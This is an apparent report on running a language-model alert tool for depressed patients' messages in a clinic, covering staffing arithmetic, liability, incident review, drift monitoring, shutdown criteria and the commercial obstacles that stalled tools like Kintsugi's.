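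| | 5% of messages flagged | 6% of messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 60 | 72 |
| Work a day | 17.5 hours | 21 hours |
| Average wait with one responder | 47 minutes | About 2 hours |
| Average wait with two responders | About 3 minutes | About 4 minutes |

With a single responder, the wait more than doubles when the alert rate rises by one percentage point. Two responders keep the wait short, though they will sometimes sit idle. Real waits would be longer in the evening if patients write more then.

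A week has 168 hours. After holidays, sickness and training, a full-time psychologist might be available for 30 of them, so keeping one responder on duty at all hours takes 5.6 full-time posts, and keeping two takes 11.2. If a quarter of the alerts are correct, one responder spends 70 minutes reviewing alerts for each correct one. A service that cannot pay for this staffing should shorten its hours of cover and tell patients it has done so, as the invented clinic does.

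### Liability and incident review

If a psychologist misses an alert and a patient comes to harm, it may be unclear who is responsible. The FDA's minutes record several views. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said organisations that deploy a tool are typically liable, because technology companies have no malpractice system. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought developers should be primarily accountable when a tool directly causes harm, but noted that misuse by others complicates this.

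European law is moving some of the risk to developers. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological damage as harm. The directive does not remove a clinic's own duty of care.

The clinic's contract should make the supplier responsible for software failures and for changes it did not announce, and the clinic responsible for staffing and clinical decisions. In a dispute, the stored timings can help the clinic by showing that a psychologist reviewed the message promptly, or hurt it by showing that the alert went unread all afternoon.

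After any suicide attempt, emergency admission or serious complaint involving a monitored patient, the clinic should hold a review within a few days, whether or not the tool raised an alert. The reviewers use the stored records to establish what the patient wrote, what the model produced, what the psychologist saw and what happened next. They need the exact model version used at the time, because a newer one might score the same message differently. The review should look for the step that failed before anyone retrains the model, because a missed call and a missed symptom need different remedies. In the EU, a manufacturer must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if the patient died.

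### Monitoring after launch

A tool's performance can get worse over time, or drift, even if no one changes the tool. Arnaout and colleagues treat maintenance as a separate part of evaluation. It includes checking whether a tool still works as its users and their language change. The FDA's advisers heard different views on who should be responsible for this. Jacobson wanted developers to test their systems continuously while the FDA audited the process. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the FDA should examine the risk of drift before authorising a device. In either case, the clinic needs its own checks, because neither the developer nor the FDA sees all of the clinic's patients.

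Every few months, staff can collect unfamiliar slang from messages, add it to the clinic's list of unmistakable phrases and test whether the tool recognises it.

*Patient mix.* The clinic expects about 60 alerts a week. Random variation would usually keep the number between 45 and 75, so a week with 90 needs investigating. But the number of alerts can stay normal while their accuracy falls. If the clinic starts to accept patients with milder depression, the share of messages from people who are getting worse might fall from 6% to 3%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool would still raise about 53 alerts a week, which is within the usual range, but the share of correct ones would drop from 27% to 14%. The weekly PHQ-9 scores would reveal this change.

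A company that hosts a language model may change it without telling the clinic. The contract should fix the version and require notice before the company retires it. The clinic can also run the same 200 archived messages through the model every night and compare the results with earlier ones. Saha and Edgcomb recommend setting the model's randomness to zero, so that a locally run model gives the same output each time. Hosted models can still vary slightly, so the clinic should measure the normal variation first. If far more of the archived messages than usual cross the alert threshold, the model or another part of the system has changed.

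Planned updates also need testing before use. American manufacturers can agree on some of them with the FDA in advance through a Predetermined Change Control Plan.

Psychologists can label each alert as they close it, but a single "not useful" button wouldn't record why the alert wasn't useful. The clinic should offer separate labels for "the tool misread the message", "correct, but I already knew" and "correct, but no action needed". A model retrained on these labels alone would learn nothing about the cases it misses, so psychologists should also label a random sample of unflagged messages.

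Successful calls can make the tool look less accurate. If calls prevent the expected rise in PHQ-9 score for a third of the 16 patients whom the tool correctly flags each week, the share of correct alerts appears to fall from 27% to 18%. A developer who retrained the model on these results would train it not to flag patients like those the calls had helped. Records from the silent-running stage, when nobody acted on the scores, are a safer source of training labels.

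### When to switch the tool off

The clinic should write down the conditions for stopping before it starts, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| An alert appears in the wrong patient's record, or quotes words the patient did not write | Switch off at once |
| The hosted model changes without notice | Switch off until the new version passes the tests on stored messages |
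| Neither the duty psychologist nor the deputy is available | Suspend alerts for those hours |
| More than 10% of alerts miss the two-hour limit for two weeks in a row | Add staff or raise the threshold within a week, or switch off |
| Sensitivity falls below 55% over three months | Switch off and find the cause |
| A patient comes to serious harm and the tool may have contributed | Switch off until the review is complete |

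The limit of 55% is below the 64% sensitivity the clinic expects, to allow for chance. Three months should bring about 300 messages from patients who are getting worse, which gives a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. Several messages may come from the same patient, so the true margin is somewhat wider.

Any duty psychologist should be able to switch the tool off without asking permission, but restarting it should require the clinical lead's approval. While it is off, staff read messages in order of arrival. They should practise this a few times a year, because a team that has relied on the tool to order messages for months may have no time set aside for reading them all.

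### Why prototypes stall

Almost no text tools have reached routine care, so most of the evidence about what stops them comes from developers, payers and regulators, and little comes from studies of clinics that tried to adopt one.

Researchers need a clinical partner and a legal agreement to read patients' messages, so access to clinical data is an early obstacle. Even Saha and Edgcomb's tutorial on clinical notes uses notes generated by language models, and they present their results only as proof that the software runs. Researchers also tend to address legal questions late. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* (Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of AI in mental health and found that six addressed legal compliance and seven checked for bias.

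Trials and regulation then cost more than most research groups can raise. Kintsugi, an American company, tried to detect depression and anxiety from 20 seconds of speech. It analysed how people spoke, not what they said, but a text company would face similar costs. Kintsugi had good evidence by the standards of this field. Its slides for the FDA's advisers described a prospective, double-blind study that compared its model with a structured clinical interview. At the advisers' November 2025 meeting, its chief executive, Grace Chang, complained of long regulatory cycles and unclear routes to payment.

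By February 2026, Kintsugi had closed. Chang wrote in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company had put $30 million into the work and would release its models for anyone to use. Chang also mentioned poor timing and a "distressed market". Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) puts the cost of the regulatory work at $16 million over four years and reports that Kintsugi never filed its application for De Novo review, the FDA's route for new kinds of device. Innolitics sells regulatory advice, so it has an interest in presenting this as a regulatory failure, but Chang's complaints at the meeting are consistent with that account.

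Approval does not guarantee an income either. Pear Therapeutics went bankrupt in 2023 despite having FDA authorisation for three treatment apps. Bradley Karlin of the research agency ARPA-H told the FDA's advisers that payers want measurable outcomes, lasting use and eventually lower costs, and that they now expect evidence from ordinary care as well as from trials. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute reported that self-guided tools for depression and anxiety generally saved money, while products that combined software with human care increased total spending. A tool that sends alerts to psychologists also requires human work, so its developers will probably have to show that it prevents something expensive, such as hospital admissions.

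American policy may ease the payment problem. Medicare planned to start ACCESS, a payment model that covers depression and other chronic conditions, in July 2026. JD Supra's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins* describes a matching FDA pilot that lets manufacturers supply devices for this care while still collecting evidence.

A tool that has approval and funding may still fail to reach routine care if it is unclear who must respond to its alerts. As the Vanderbilt trial showed, clinicians may decline or ignore even alerts that interrupt their work. An alert gives someone a new duty, and a clinic that has not reduced that person's other work should expect the same result. Developers can check for this problem before they build anything by asking the clinic who would answer the first alert and which budget would pay for that person's time.
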